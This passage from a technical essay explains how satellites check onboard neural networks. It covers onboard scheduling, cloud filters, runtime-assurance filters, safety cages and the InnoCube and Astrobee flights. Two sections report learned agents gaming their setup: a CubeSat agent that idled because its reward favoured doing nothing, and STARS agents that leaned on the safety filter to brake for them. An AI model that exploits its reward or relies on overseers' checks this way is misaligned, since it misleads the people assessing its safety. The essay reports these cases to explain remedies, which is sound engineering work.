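In the CogniSAT-6 tests, the satellite chose where to look during a pass that people had selected in advance. Onboard scheduling goes further by adding new observations to the satellite's timetable. Ubotica lists AI-driven scheduling among CogniSAT-6's goals, and announced on 4 November 2026 that it had demonstrated onboard scheduling on an operational satellite. According to NewsBreak's *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026), the satellite detected a vessel in the Pacific, then scheduled and carried out an observation by itself.

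Adding an entry to the timetable is a larger step than choosing a roll angle, because the new entry can compete with existing ones for power, memory and time. It does not by itself put a neural network in charge of the satellite, because a scheduler with checks like those on Earth Observing-1 could act without human approval and still reject most of a faulty classifier's requests.

The next step is for satellites to send requests to one another. Open Cosmos (2026) is contributing two satellites to FAME, a JPL project to connect more than 50. Ubotica expects the network to carry out hundreds of autonomous tasking commands across satellites from several operators. A satellite that detects a ship cannot track the battery charge or storage of every satellite that could photograph the ship. The receiving satellite therefore needs its own checks, even if the sender has already applied some.

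### The CubeSat agent that flew without authority

Whitney and Melville's reinforcement-learning agent, which chooses between Drift, Charge and Desaturate, flew only in shadow mode. It ran on LIME, a three-unit CubeSat belonging to another organisation, in a container isolated from the flight software. Whitney and Melville report work on the first four of six planned phases, which end with tests of the software's connections on the satellite. The agent would gain authority only in the last two phases, which are future work.

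The flight exposed mistakes in those connections. Some telemetry, including the reaction wheel speeds, reached the agent in the wrong columns, and some units differed from those in the simulation. An agent with authority would have acted on these wrong inputs. A gate could easily miss such an error, because Charge is a permitted action even if the agent chose it after mistaking a wheel speed for another measurement. The team rewrote the code to find each measurement by name instead of by position.

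Shadow mode also depends on what the satellite sends back. To fit the data allowance, the team at first sent down little more than the agent's choices, which made it difficult to match each choice to the telemetry it was based on. The team restored the telemetry after getting a larger allowance.

The agent probably chose Drift so often because of its reward, which was the share of each simulated six-month mission that the satellite survived, with a penalty for running out of battery or overloading the wheels. If a simulated satellite usually survives when the agent does nothing, doing nothing scores well. Whitney and Melville now plan rewards tied to useful work.

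Evidence that learned planners can outperform conventional ones comes mostly from simulation. Whitney and Melville cite a learned planner that scheduled over 85% of feasible imaging tasks, compared with 50% for a conventional method. Another photographed 34.09 targets on average, only 1% more than the 33.77 photographed by a rule-based planner. The two differed more in safety. The learned planner never activated the simulated satellite's runtime assurance, while the rule-based one did so 6.85% of the time.

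### Deleting the cloudy images

A filter that deletes images on board is an exception to the usual pattern of request and check, because its output takes effect directly. A later pass cannot recover what a deleted image showed. ESA's Φsat-1, launched in 2020, carried the cloud detector CloudScout, which was meant to pass on only images with less than 70% cloud. Its developers reported 92% accuracy and 1% false positives (usable images misclassified as cloudy) in tests before launch. Most of its errors would therefore have let cloudy images through, which wastes bandwidth but loses no usable images. ESA's Φsat-2, launched in 2024, runs several AI applications, including cloud and ship detection.

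A cloud filter with a low error rate can still cause a serious loss of data. Suppose a satellite takes 1,000 images a day, of which 600 are cloudy and 400 are clear, and its filter deletes 95% of the cloudy images and 2% of the clear ones. The filter deletes 578 images a day, leaving the satellite less than half as much data to send. Of those, 570 are cloudy and eight are clear, so the satellite loses about 2,900 clear images a year.

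Those eight are probably not random, because smoke and snow can look like cloud. The same totals could break down like this.

| Kind of image (invented figures) | Taken per day | Share deleted | Deleted per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 600 | 95% | 570 |
| Clear, ordinary ground | 390 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Clear, with smoke or snow | 10 | 60% | 6 |

Most users would never notice a problem, but someone studying wildfires would lose more than half of the relevant images.

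One remedy is to rank images instead of deleting them. The satellite sends the clearest first and keeps the rest until it needs the space. If it takes 1,000 images a day, sends 430 and can store 5,000, the storage fills in almost nine days. This gives people time to request an image, but if nobody does, the satellite eventually deletes nearly the same images it would have deleted without ranking.

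Thumbnails help people decide which rejected images to request. A copy shrunk twentyfold in each direction has 1/400 as many pixels, so thumbnails of all 578 rejected images take up about as much space as one and a half full images. Someone who spots smoke in a thumbnail can request the original if the satellite still has it. Otherwise, they know the filter made a mistake but can't recover the full image.

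A short written result can serve a similar purpose. *The future of maritime security, in one observation, over Kharg Island* (Nolan, 2026) describes how CogniSAT-6 detected four ships near an Iranian oil terminal. The ships' positions and sizes reached the ground in minutes, and the full image followed much later. Earth Observing-1 could reduce the data from an eruption even further by sending only the hot pixels, typically 5 to 30 out of about 262,000. But if the software deletes the rest of the image, it also deletes any lava pixels it failed to recognise.

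The satellite can also send down a random sample of the images that the filter rejects, as in Geng and colleagues' always-kept sample, described earlier. In the example, a 2% sample comes to about 12 full images a day and would contain a good one about every six days. If a change of season made the filter reject 20% of clear images, the sample would contain one or two good ones every day, and engineers would soon notice. The sample recovers only 2% of the good images the filter rejects, so it mainly serves to measure the filter's errors. Fixed code has to choose the sample without using the filter's score, or the sample may miss the same images the filter does.

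Dynamic targeting can cause a similar loss without deleting anything. If the forward view shows cloud and the satellite skips the scene, it never takes the main photograph. Keeping a sample of the forward images would let engineers check those decisions, and the satellite could occasionally photograph a scene it would otherwise skip.

A fixed rule can control when images are deleted, whatever the filter recommends. On 15 July 2004, Earth Observing-1 was due to send its stored images to the ground and then clear its recorder. The executive blocked the transmission because a mistaken rule required the radio's voltage and current to be at their operating levels before the radio was on. Tests had missed the mistake because the ground test equipment had no radio and always supplied the "on" values. The executive also rejected the command to clear the recorder, because another rule allowed this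 only after a successful transmission. Operators then started the transmission by hand and recovered the images.

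## Filters between a learned controller and the actuators

A planner that schedules photographs can take minutes to check a request, but a learned controller that sets wheel torques may send a new command every second, and each command changes the motion from which the next one starts. The check, or filter, therefore has to run inside the control loop, just before the actuators (the wheels, thrusters and magnetic coils that move the satellite). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats such a filter as a function that takes the satellite's current state and the controller's desired command and returns the command that goes to the actuators.

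This function does not depend on how the controller works. The command could come from a neural network, a conventional algorithm or a person, and engineers can replace the network without verifying the filter again.

### Clipping and shutting off

The simplest filter clips each command to a fixed range. If engineers limit a satellite's angular acceleration to 3 degrees per second squared, the filter computes

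*u* = max(−3, min(3, *c*))

where *c* is the controller's command and *u* is the one the actuators receive. A request for 8 becomes 3. But a request for 1 passes every time, and after 30 seconds of such requests a satellite that started at rest is turning at 30 degrees per second.

A cut-off responds to the satellite's motion instead, and might shut the controller off when the rotation rate reaches 20 degrees per second. The satellite then keeps turning at that rate, because there is almost no friction in orbit to slow it down.

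A cut-off can also come too late. Suppose a satellite that can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared is 50 metres from another satellite and closing at 1.5 metres per second, the speed at which DART hit MUBLCOM. It needs 112.5 metres to stop, so braking can no longer prevent the collision, even though the satellite has not yet broken a rule against touching the other one.

### The safe set

A better filter has to work with the states from which the satellite can still avoid trouble. The 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues separates these from the states that merely break no rule at the moment, which it calls the constraint set. The safe set *S* is usually smaller. Once the satellite is in it, a suitable controller can keep it there:

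if *x*(*t*₀) is in *S*, then *x*(*t*) is in *S* for all *t* ≥ *t*₀

Here *x* is the state, the list of numbers describing the satellite's motion and resources. The size of the safe set depends on the actuators, since stronger brakes make higher speeds safe.

Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), the US Air Force Research Laboratory's programme on neural-network control of satellites, used this idea throughout. In the STARS paper, Hobbs and colleagues write the safe set as

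*S* = { *x* : *hᵢ*(*x*) ≥ 0 for *i* = 1, …, *M* }

Each *hᵢ* is a safety margin for one of *M* constraints, positive when there is room to spare and zero at the constraint's limit.

The definition works only if engineers choose the margins well. In the braking example, using distance alone as the margin would give the constraint set, which includes states where the satellite is moving too fast to stop in time. A correct margin is *h* = 0.02 × distance − speed², because a satellite braking at 0.01 metres per second squared needs speed²/0.02 metres to stop. At 50 metres, this allows a closing speed of up to 1 metre per second.

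Engineers often cannot find such a formula for a satellite with many constraints. The filter can instead simulate a backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that the manoeuvre breaks no constraint and ends somewhere the satellite can safely stay. This takes more computing in flight, and errors grow the further ahead the simulation runs.

### Switching to a backup

The Simplex design pairs the learned controller with a backup controller, usually a simpler one that engineers have verified. The switching formula in the STARS paper, in the notation used here, is

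*u* = *c* if *φ*(*x*, *c*) is in *S*
*u* = *b* otherwise

where *b* is the backup's command. The term *φ*(*x*, *c*) is the predicted state after the controller's command has acted for one time step, as *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) explains.

Looking one step ahead is enough because engineers define *S* as a set of states from which the backup will work. If the next state is in *S*, the filter can let the command through. Otherwise, it switches to the backup immediately, while the satellite is still in a state that the backup can handle.

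The best evidence that this works comes from aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter predicts whether a standard recovery, rolling the wings level and pulling up, would still clear the ground. In May 2016 the unverified controller was a human, a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived, and the system took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

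Switching between the learned controller and a backup can make the wheels alternate between full acceleration and full braking, which engineers call chatter. Suppose a satellite has a rotation limit of 20 degrees per second, and its controller always requests an increase of 3 degrees per second. Once a second, the filter either accepts the request or has the backup slow the satellite by the same amount. At 18 degrees per second, the request would take the satellite to 21, so the backup brakes and the rate falls to 15. The filter then accepts the next request, the rate returns to 18, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can prevent this by latching the switch, so that the backup stays in control until the rate has fallen to 10, for example, or until an operator resets the switch.

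In their 2026 framework for testing spacecraft autonomy, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of backup controller that can take over from the network. A recovery controller only gets the satellite out of danger, while a reversionary controller can also finish the mission, though probably less well than the network would have.

A Simplex filter also limits the learned controller to states from which engineers have shown that the backup works. If they can verify the backup only at rotation rates up to 12 degrees per second, the controller cannot use rates from 12 to 20, even if they would be safe. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to recover some of this range by giving the filter several backups and switching among them. They apply this to path-following by mobile robots,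 and the system stayed safe when they injected faults.

### Changing the command as little as possible

An active set invariance filter usually alters a command instead of replacing it. At each step it solves a small optimization problem, which the STARS paper gives in this form:

choose *u* to minimise ‖*c* − *u*‖²
subject to *Bᵢ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for *i* = 1, …, *M*

The filter limits the available commands to those that satisfy every barrier condition *Bᵢ* and picks the one closest to the request. If the request already satisfies every condition, it passes unchanged.

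The barrier condition limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. For a satellite whose motion follows *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes how the state changes without any command and *g* the effect of the actuators, the condition is

*Bᵢ*(*x*, *u*) = ∇*hᵢ*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + *α*(*hᵢ*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The part before *α* is the rate at which the margin changes under the command *u*. The function *α* is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin grows. A large margin may therefore shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. The margin is called a control barrier function if there is always an available command that meets this condition.

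(The STARS paper prints the condition with a supremum over all available commands. Read literally, that tests whether any acceptable command exists, which is a different question from whether a particular command is acceptable. The 2021 tutorial separates the two. The filter applies the condition above to each command, and designers have to show beforehand that some available command will meet it in every safe state.)

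### Twenty degrees per second

Take a satellite turning about one axis at a rate *ω*, in degrees per second, with a limit of 20. The command is the angular acceleration *a*, so *ω* changes at the rate *a*. The margin is *h* = 20 − *ω*, which changes at the rate −*a*. If engineers choose *α*(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the barrier condition becomes −*a* + 0.5(20 − *ω*) ≥ 0, or

*a* ≤ 0.5(20 − *ω*)

Suppose the learned controller keeps requesting an acceleration of 3.

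| Rotation rate (°/s) | Highest acceleration allowed (°/s²) | Command after the filter (°/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 14 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | −1 | −1 |

At 5 degrees per second, the filter lets the request through, but at 18 degrees per second it cuts the request to 1. In the last row, something has pushed the satellite past the limit, so the filter slows the satellite down.

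From 14 degrees per second upwards, the gap between the satellite's rotation rate and the limit of 20 shrinks by the same proportion each second. It starts at 6, falls to about 0.8 after four seconds and never reaches zero, so the rate settles just below 20 instead of bouncing between 15 and 18. A second condition, *a* ≥ −0.5(20 + *ω*), limits rotation in the other direction.

The factor of 0.5 is a design choice. With a factor of 2, the filter would leave the request unchanged up to 18.5 degrees per second and then intervene more sharply.

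The filter also has to run often enough. If it updated only every three seconds, the acceleration of 1 permitted at a rate of 18 would take the satellite to 21 before the next check. The filter would then slow it to 19.5, and the rate would overshoot again. Such delays may be one reason Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of optimizing filters, although the 2021 tutorial describes these filters' output as smooth.

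Real satellites turn about three axes, and a limit on total rotation rate is then not generally a safe set. A tumbling body can speed up without any torque as its motion shifts from one axis to another. The tutorial's solution is to limit rotational energy, which stays constant without torque. The margin becomes *h* = *K* − *ω*ᵀ*Jω*, where *ω* is now a list of three rates, *J* describes how the satellite's mass is distributed, and *K* sets the limit. With *α*(*h*) = *h*, the condition is

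*K* − *ω*ᵀ*Jω* − 2*ω*ᵀ*u* ≥ 0

where *u* is the torque. Zero torque always satisfies it inside the safe set, so the filter never runs out of acceptable commands for this constraint.

The filter can make these small corrections only if it has access to torque or thrust commands. On some satellites, the learned controller sends target directions to another company's attitude software, which works out the torques. Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter at this higher level can only adjust the target direction or switch to a backup, and that it intervenes more often than necessary and cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed.

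### The safety cage

European engineers use the broader term "safety cage" for the rules and backups around a learned model. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends placing the model in such a cage, whose rules cut every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one. The states between the two are warning states, in which there is still time to intervene. A rule can respond by inhibition, which prevents a change (e.g. blocking a thruster firing), or by action, which forces one (e.g. firing a thruster to move away from another satellite).

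The cage can use almost any tool that does not depend on machine learning. For a model that chooses the angle of the solar panels, the handbook suggests checking temperature sensors to see which side of the spacecraft the Sun is heating. Other tools compare the model's output with a physics calculation, check whether the input resembles the training data, or give a person a veto. Runtime assurance is one of the strictest parts of the cage.

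ECSS illustrates the design process with a lunar lander that uses a model to estimate its height and time its engine firing. Firing late means a crash, while firing early wastes fuel but may be recoverable, so the cage should mainly guard against late firing. A conventional algorithm could estimate the height in parallel, and a referee could give its estimate more weight as the lander nears the ground, even though the algorithm is less precise than the model.

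The handbook warns against making a cage so tight that the model is no longer useful, or so loose that dangerous outputs get through. It illustrates the difficulty with a rendezvous, in which a model estimates the distance to another spacecraft from camera images. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with measurements, calculates the range in which that distance should lie. An estimate outside the range raises an alarm, and FDIR can then fall back on other sensors or move the spacecraft away.

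Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the Kalman filter's prediction is exact. A range of ±0.5 metres would reject 62% of perfectly ordinary estimates. A range of ±3 metres would reject only 0.3%, but even that means an alarm about every six minutes at one estimate per second. A range of ±20 metres would almost never raise a false alarm, and it would accept an estimate of 30 metres when the other spacecraft was only 12 metres away. (The attitude controller on InnoCube flew inside limits of its own, and they faced the same trade-off.)

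The ECSS handbook also advises engineers, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". Two networks trained on similar images may misjudge the same shadow, in which case the second would not catch the first one's mistake. ECSS expects future methods to let engineers verify some critical models directly and remove them from the cage.

### STARS and the agents that leaned on the filter

STARS applied filters to a hypothetical mission in which one satellite flies around another to inspect it. The programme set out to enforce 14 constraints at once, and its paper lists 11, which cover these hazards:

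| Hazard | What the inspecting satellite has to do |
|---|---|
| Collision | Keep its distance, slow down as it approaches, and follow a path that would miss the other satellite even if the thrusters failed |
| Leaving the area or moving too aggressively | Stay within a maximum distance and within limits on speed and rotation rate |
| Sun pointing | Keep sensitive instruments from pointing at the Sun |
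| Power | Hold attitudes that generate enough electricity |
| Heat | Keep every component from becoming too hot or too cold |
| Lost contact | Hold attitudes that allow communication with a ground station |
| Fuel | Stay within a limit on total use |

An optimizing filter enforced most of these constraints, and a switch handled those, such as fuel, that the team could not express as barrier functions. The satellite cannot recover spent fuel, so a filter that only adjusted each command could let it use too much to leave safely. A switch can send the satellite to a safe orbit while it still has enough fuel to get there. Hobbs and colleagues describe one such orbit, an ellipse around the inspected satellite that takes no fuel to maintain.

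The team also studied the effect of keeping a filter active during training. The filter can guide the agent towards safe and successful behaviour. But if the reward does not penalise the filter's interventions, the agent can come to depend on the filter to take over in risky states instead of learning to behave safely there itself.

In the rotation example, an agent that earns reward for turning quickly can request an acceleration of 3 at all times, because the filter will do the braking. In every test with the filter on, the satellite stays below 20 degrees per second. With the filter off, the same agent would take it from rest past that speed in under seven seconds. Counting the filter's interventions would reveal this problem, which a record of constraint violations would miss. Slightly penalizing the agent for each intervention gives it a reason to slow down earlier, and ECSS similarly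 suggests penalizing closeness to the cage's limits during training.

An agent's dependence on the filter matters more if people can change the filter during a mission. In the prototype interface for STARS, operators can rank the constraints, set their values and turn some of them off. The team found more opportunities for people to direct the filter than to direct the learned agent, whose training was already complete. However, an operator who relaxed a limit might not know how much the agent relied on it. The STARS paper leaves studies of operators using the interface to future work.

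### Astrobee: a proposal that the optimizer can rewrite

A network can also propose a whole trajectory for an optimizer to correct. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes a test of this on 13 February 2025 with Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 centimetres wide that flies inside the station.

Planning a path for Astrobee is slow because rotation and obstacles make the problem non-convex, so a solver can't always reach the best answer just by moving downhill. The optimizer starts with a guess, replaces the hard problem with an easier approximation near that guess, solves the approximation, and repeats from the new answer. The first guess is normally a straight line, but in the experiment a neural network supplied a better one. The network took in 20 numbers describing the start, the goal and an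 obstacle, and returned 76 coefficients describing a complete trajectory and the forces needed to follow it. The researchers had trained it on about 13,000 trajectories that the same optimizer solved on the ground.

The optimizer still enforced the limits on speed, force and torque and the minimum distance from the virtual obstacles, so the network's proposal could not override these limits.

| Type of trajectory | Iterations from a straight line | Iterations from the network's guess |
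|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 2,096 (8.3 s) | 2,357 (8.9 s) |
| With rotation | 634 (2.6 s) | 254 (1.1 s) |
| Obstacle like those in training | 4,182 (14.3 s) | 2,106 (7.0 s) |
| Unfamiliar obstacle | 2,855 (11.2 s) | 3,065 (12.7 s) |

The network reduced the optimizer's iterations by 60% with rotation and by 50% with familiar obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, most of its guesses broke the constraints, for example by going straight through the obstacle, and the optimizer had to repair them. This added about a second and a half of computing on average, but the same mistake could have caused a collision if the controller's commands had taken direct effect.

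A late answer can still be a problem, and the researchers had to tune the optimizer to finish within the time that Astrobee's software allowed. The network's guess may also influence the route, because the optimizer finds a good solution near its starting point, which is not always the best one overall. Banerjee and colleagues report that starting from a straight line and starting from the network's guess led to the same final trajectories, but for familiar obstacles the quantity the optimizer minimizes averaged 0.57 from the straight line and 0.39 from the guess.

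*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of starting guess among the ways to connect learned models to space robots. Its main advantage is that a conventional solver keeps the explicit model of motion and the constraints, whatever the network outputs.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

According to the 2021 tutorial, a filter with a verified safe set guarantees safety for all time, whatever controller it supervises. This mathematical guarantee holds only if its premises are true, and each of them can fail on a real satellite.

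The filter needs an accurate estimate of the satellite's state. If the satellite is rotating at 18 degrees per second but the estimate is 10, the filter allows an acceleration of up to 5 degrees per second squared. It therefore passes a requested acceleration of 3, and one second later the satellite is rotating at 21 degrees per second. Hitomi's wrong attitude estimate would have caused the same kind of error in a filter. Astrobee's position estimate drifted in parts of the station with few visual features, even when the planned path was ideal. The team kept the robot to areas with more features, reduced rotation, and added a rule that aborted the motion and let a person take over.

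Engineers can allow for small estimation errors by tightening the limit. If the estimated rate is never wrong by more than 2 degrees per second, a limit of 18 on the estimate keeps the true rate from exceeding 20. Larger errors call for independent sensors, checks that readings are plausible, and a monitor that detects when data stop arriving. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a supporting component has failed, because a pull-up with the wrong attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground. On a satellite, disabling the filter would leave the learned controller unsupervised, so it is safer to switch to a backup that does not need the failed sensor.

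A wrong model of the satellite's motion causes similar trouble. Suppose a leaking thruster adds an acceleration of 0.5 that the model does not include. The filter in the worked example then lets the satellite settle at 21 degrees per second, where the braking command of −0.5 balances the leak. Engineers can prevent this by including a bounded disturbance in the model and requiring the barrier condition to hold in the worst case. In this example, the condition becomes *a* ≤ 0.5(20 − *ω*) − 0.5, which keeps the rate at or below 20 with the leak. Without the leak, the filter holds the rate to 19, one degree per second below the limit. No sensible bound covers a thruster table with reversed signs like Hitomi's, though. Engineers have to catch an error like that in testing or by checking in flight that commands have the expected effect.

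The list of constraints also has to be complete. A filter that limits only rotation rate will let a learned controller point a camera at the Sun if the satellite turns slowly enough. STARS began with a hazard analysis, and ECSS recommends going through each component, asking how it could fail and tracing the effect on the whole system. These methods make omissions less likely but cannot prove that the list is complete.

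Engineers have to account for harm that the filter itself could cause. The requirements for the F-16's collision-avoidance system were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system must not start a recovery during landing or mid-air refuelling. A satellite's filter would need a similar rule against sudden turns while the satellite is docked to another spacecraft.

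The backup controller must also be safe to use from whatever state the satellite is in. Turning the solar panels to the Sun, for example, might sweep an uncovered camera across the Sun on the way. ECSS warns that switching to the backup can take a system through unsafe states before it reaches a safe one. A filter can guard against this by simulating the complete backup manoeuvre before accepting each new command. Wang and colleagues cite a ground demonstration in which a backup controller intervened to maintain a line-of-sight constraint.

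According to the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, the backup can itself be an unverified black box, even a neural network, because it only proposes a path to safety, which a separate monitor then checks. If the next proposal fails the check, the satellite follows the last path that passed. This seems to contradict the ECSS handbook's advice against using more machine learning to mitigate the risks of machine learning. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the monitor is conventional and uses reliable data, because safety then depends on the check and not on the network. A simple backup still has an advantage, since engineers can test it thoroughly on the ground and it needs less computing power in flight.

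Finally, the constraints have to be compatible. Suppose the satellite is turning at 18 degrees per second, and keeping its camera away from the Sun requires an acceleration of at least 2. If the rotation limit allows at most 1, no command satisfies both conditions and the optimization problem has no solution. Such conflicts are a concern when one manoeuvre affects pointing, power and communication. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) includes a failed simulation that violated the Sun-exclusion, communication and battery constraints together.

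Designers can look for conflicts in advance and shrink the safe set until some command always satisfies every constraint. In the example, the satellite would have to slow down before the camera came near the Sun. Designers can also make some constraints hard, so the filter must never violate them, and others soft, so it may violate them when there is no alternative. Missing a radio contact, for instance, is usually better than blinding a camera. If the solver still finds no answer, the software needs a backup command ready, because the wheels must receive a command on time. Engineers have to rank the constraints before a conflict occurs, and their ranking determines which kind of damage the satellite risks first.

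### Whether to add a filter at all

A filter is more software that can fail, and it makes the satellite more expensive to build and test. The 2021 tutorial advises against using a filter if a simple controller could do the job, if engineers can test the main controller exhaustively, or if a failure would not endanger the system or its mission. For many satellites, that is a reason to keep the conventional attitude controller instead of using a neural network.

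Some engineers hope to prove the network safe instead. STARS worked with researchers at Stanford on a network that steers one satellite towards another in two dimensions. They proved that the satellite would eventually dock from anywhere in a bounded region, and that it would never arrive fast enough to crash. Hobbs and colleagues call this a state-of-the-art result, but such proofs still work only for problems about as small and simple as this one.

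## Neural networks that have steered satellites in orbit

The teams that have let a neural network steer a satellite have so far relied on ground tests, tight limits and short trials instead of proof. On 30 October 2025, a network from the University of Würzburg became the first to succeed, turning the CubeSat InnoCube towards a target direction and holding it there.

At least two projects had come close. HOPAS, on ESA's OPS-SAT, had a network that was meant to adjust a conventional controller's commands, but according to Djebko and colleagues, the full control loop ran only in simulation and on the ground. Advanced Space uploaded a neural-network planner to CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft near the Moon, to calculate manoeuvres on board, which is a smaller step than carrying them out. The first attempt hit a software failure and ended up testing the onboard error handling.

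### Training InnoCube's controller

InnoCube weighs 4.2 kilograms and has three reaction wheels, one for each axis. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers and returns a torque for each wheel. The inputs include the current attitude error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field, the same values from one second earlier, and the last wheel command. This gives the network enough information to infer how the satellite is responding. The network has three hidden layers of 64 nodes, and one calculation takes 38 milliseconds on the satellite's microcontroller.

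Djebko and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation. A first version, the base agent, learned to turn a simulated satellite to random attitudes and earned the largest reward for getting within about 1 degree of the target. The real satellite was bound to differ from the simulated one, so the team kept changing the simulation. They varied the moments of inertia, which describe how hard the satellite is to turn about each axis, by up to 15%, and added sensor noise based on measurements of a ground copy in a vacuum chamber.

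After launch, but before the first test, the operators tightened the safety limits. The base agent had trained with no limit on rotation rate, and now the satellite would shut its controller off at 20 degrees per second about any axis. The team flew the base agent once anyway, then retrained it for another billion steps, which is about 32 years of flight at one command per second. The new reward included this penalty:

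5 × Σₖ max(0, |*ωₖ*| − 10)²

where *ωₖ* is the rotation rate about axis *k* in degrees per second. The penalty is zero up to 10 degrees per second, and four times as large at 14 as at 12. It gave the network a reason to stay well below the shutdown limit, which avoids the habit of leaning on a filter that the STARS team warned about. A second penalty discouraged abrupt changes of command, because the network might otherwise have earned its reward by jerking the wheels back and forth.

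### What could stop it

InnoCube's software surrounded the network with a safety cage of the kind ECSS recommends. One part clipped the commands.

| Quantity | Wheel's maximum in the simulation | First flight | Later flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed (rpm) | 16,400 | 1,000, 1,000 and 500 | 1,500, 1,500 and 700 |
| Wheel acceleration (rpm per second) | 336 | 50 | 100 |

The limit on wheel speed matters most, because a wheel can give the satellite only as much angular momentum as it stores. Given the moments of inertia in the team's simulation, a satellite starting from rest with wheels at the later limits could reach about 12 degrees per second around two of its axes and about 24 around its long axis, where it is easiest to turn. Clipping alone therefore did not guarantee that the rate would stay below 20 degrees per second.

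The other safeguard was a monitor that ran in parallel with the control loop and independently of it. It compared telemetry with limits that operators set by command. If a value went outside its limit, the monitor would disable the controller and leave the satellite idle, with no commands going to the wheels or magnetic coils. After a set period, it would also switch off the wheels. Only an operator could start a new experiment.

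As with any cut-off, the satellite would keep turning afterwards. InnoCube can tolerate this because it has solar panels on all four long sides and generates more power than it uses even while tumbling. A satellite with panels on only one side might drain its battery while tumbling, so it would need a backup controller to stop the rotation. The InnoCube team could have programmed the magnetic coils to do this automatically, but judged it unnecessary at the rotation rates it saw.

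The monitor was separate software, but it still depended on the satellite's sensors. If a gyroscope wrongly read zero, both the network and the rule on rotation rate could respond incorrectly. The limit on wheel speed used a different measurement, so it offered some protection against this fault.

### Thirteen turns out of thirteen

In the first flight test, InnoCube started about 149 degrees from its target and was rotating at nearly 3 degrees per second. The base agent brought it to within 1 degree of the target on all three axes in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. Operators ran the test live during a ground contact.

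By December the satellite could run a list of commands unsupervised, but only for 15 minutes at a time because of safety and power constraints. In one run, the retrained network made seven manoeuvres, six of which were the same 120-degree turn. In another, it made six manoeuvres that were more varied. To set up a turn, the software relabelled the satellite's current attitude as, for example, 120 degrees from the target. A manoeuvre counted as complete once the error had stayed below 1 degree on every axis for 15 seconds. The network completed all 13 manoeuvres, taking between 44 and 124 seconds for each, and the errors stayed below 1 degree until the next manoeuvre.

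These errors are relative to the attitude that the satellite computed, which could differ from its true attitude. InnoCube has no star tracker, and in these tests it computed its attitude only by adding up gyroscope readings. A gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees per second would shift the computed attitude by more than a degree in two minutes, and nothing in the data would show it. That is acceptable for testing the controller, which can only follow the attitude it receives, but the tests don't show that the network could aim a camera to within a degree.

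The wheels behaved worse than in the simulation. After being off, each one took up to 20 seconds to respond to commands, and the delay differed from wheel to wheel. At low speeds their readings could jump by more than 150 rpm, and near zero they sometimes stopped responding. On 8 December one wheel twice did nothing for several seconds despite repeated commands, then suddenly sped up. That manoeuvre took 132 seconds, but the satellite still settled on its target. The network's training had not included these faults, so this is probably the best evidence in the paper that the network can cope with conditions its designers did not foresee.

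The comparison with InnoCube's ordinary proportional-derivative (PD) controller looks impressive at first. The PD controller applies a torque that opposes the attitude error and the rotation rate, each multiplied by a fixed number.

| Test | Network: completed | PD controller: completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly repeated 120-degree turns | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Varied turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The gap is too large to be luck, but it is weak evidence about neural networks in general. Engineers had tuned the PD controller by hand for a mission whose strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees, and nobody had adjusted it after launch. The network's training rewarded errors below 1 degree and included the new safety limits. The schedule also meant that slow manoeuvres counted as failures. In the first test, a new manoeuvre began every 120 seconds, so a controller had to settle within about 105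 seconds to hold its target for 15. The PD controller did send smoother commands to the wheels. Djebko and colleagues say they have not compared the two methods at their best, but plan to do so.

### A CubeSat that turned away from the Sun

AFRL (2026) announced on 28 July that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat within a single orbit and without human intervention. Operators had uploaded the network when the satellite was already in space. Hobbs and colleagues give the technical details in their 2026 framework paper.

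Neither account names the satellite, but they almost certainly describe the same flight. Both involve a CubeSat and a network trained by reinforcement learning, with a watchdog and runtime-assurance "guardrails" as safety systems. The paper also traces its flight test to AFRL's STARS research, carries an AFRL release number, and has a co-author from the AFRL team that trained the network.

This network worked one level higher than InnoCube's. It chose pointing directions, and the satellite's conventional attitude control turned them into wheel commands. It had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a set direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The set direction moved with the satellite around its orbit, so the Sun moved relative to the satellite at up to about 4 degrees per minute.

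The two requirements sometimes conflict. If the Sun is 10 degrees from the set direction, turning the sensor 30 degrees the opposite way still leaves it only 40 degrees from the Sun. Whenever the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the set direction, no choice satisfies both requirements, and the network should give up the pointing requirement.

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation. It ran ten more with the network on the flight processor, connected to a simulator. Another eight added a copy of the satellite's attitude-control board driving real wheels. In the tests on the flight processor, the team found an error in how the software calculated the pointing commands. It also found that new commands were arriving before the satellite had settled from the last one, so it sent them less often.

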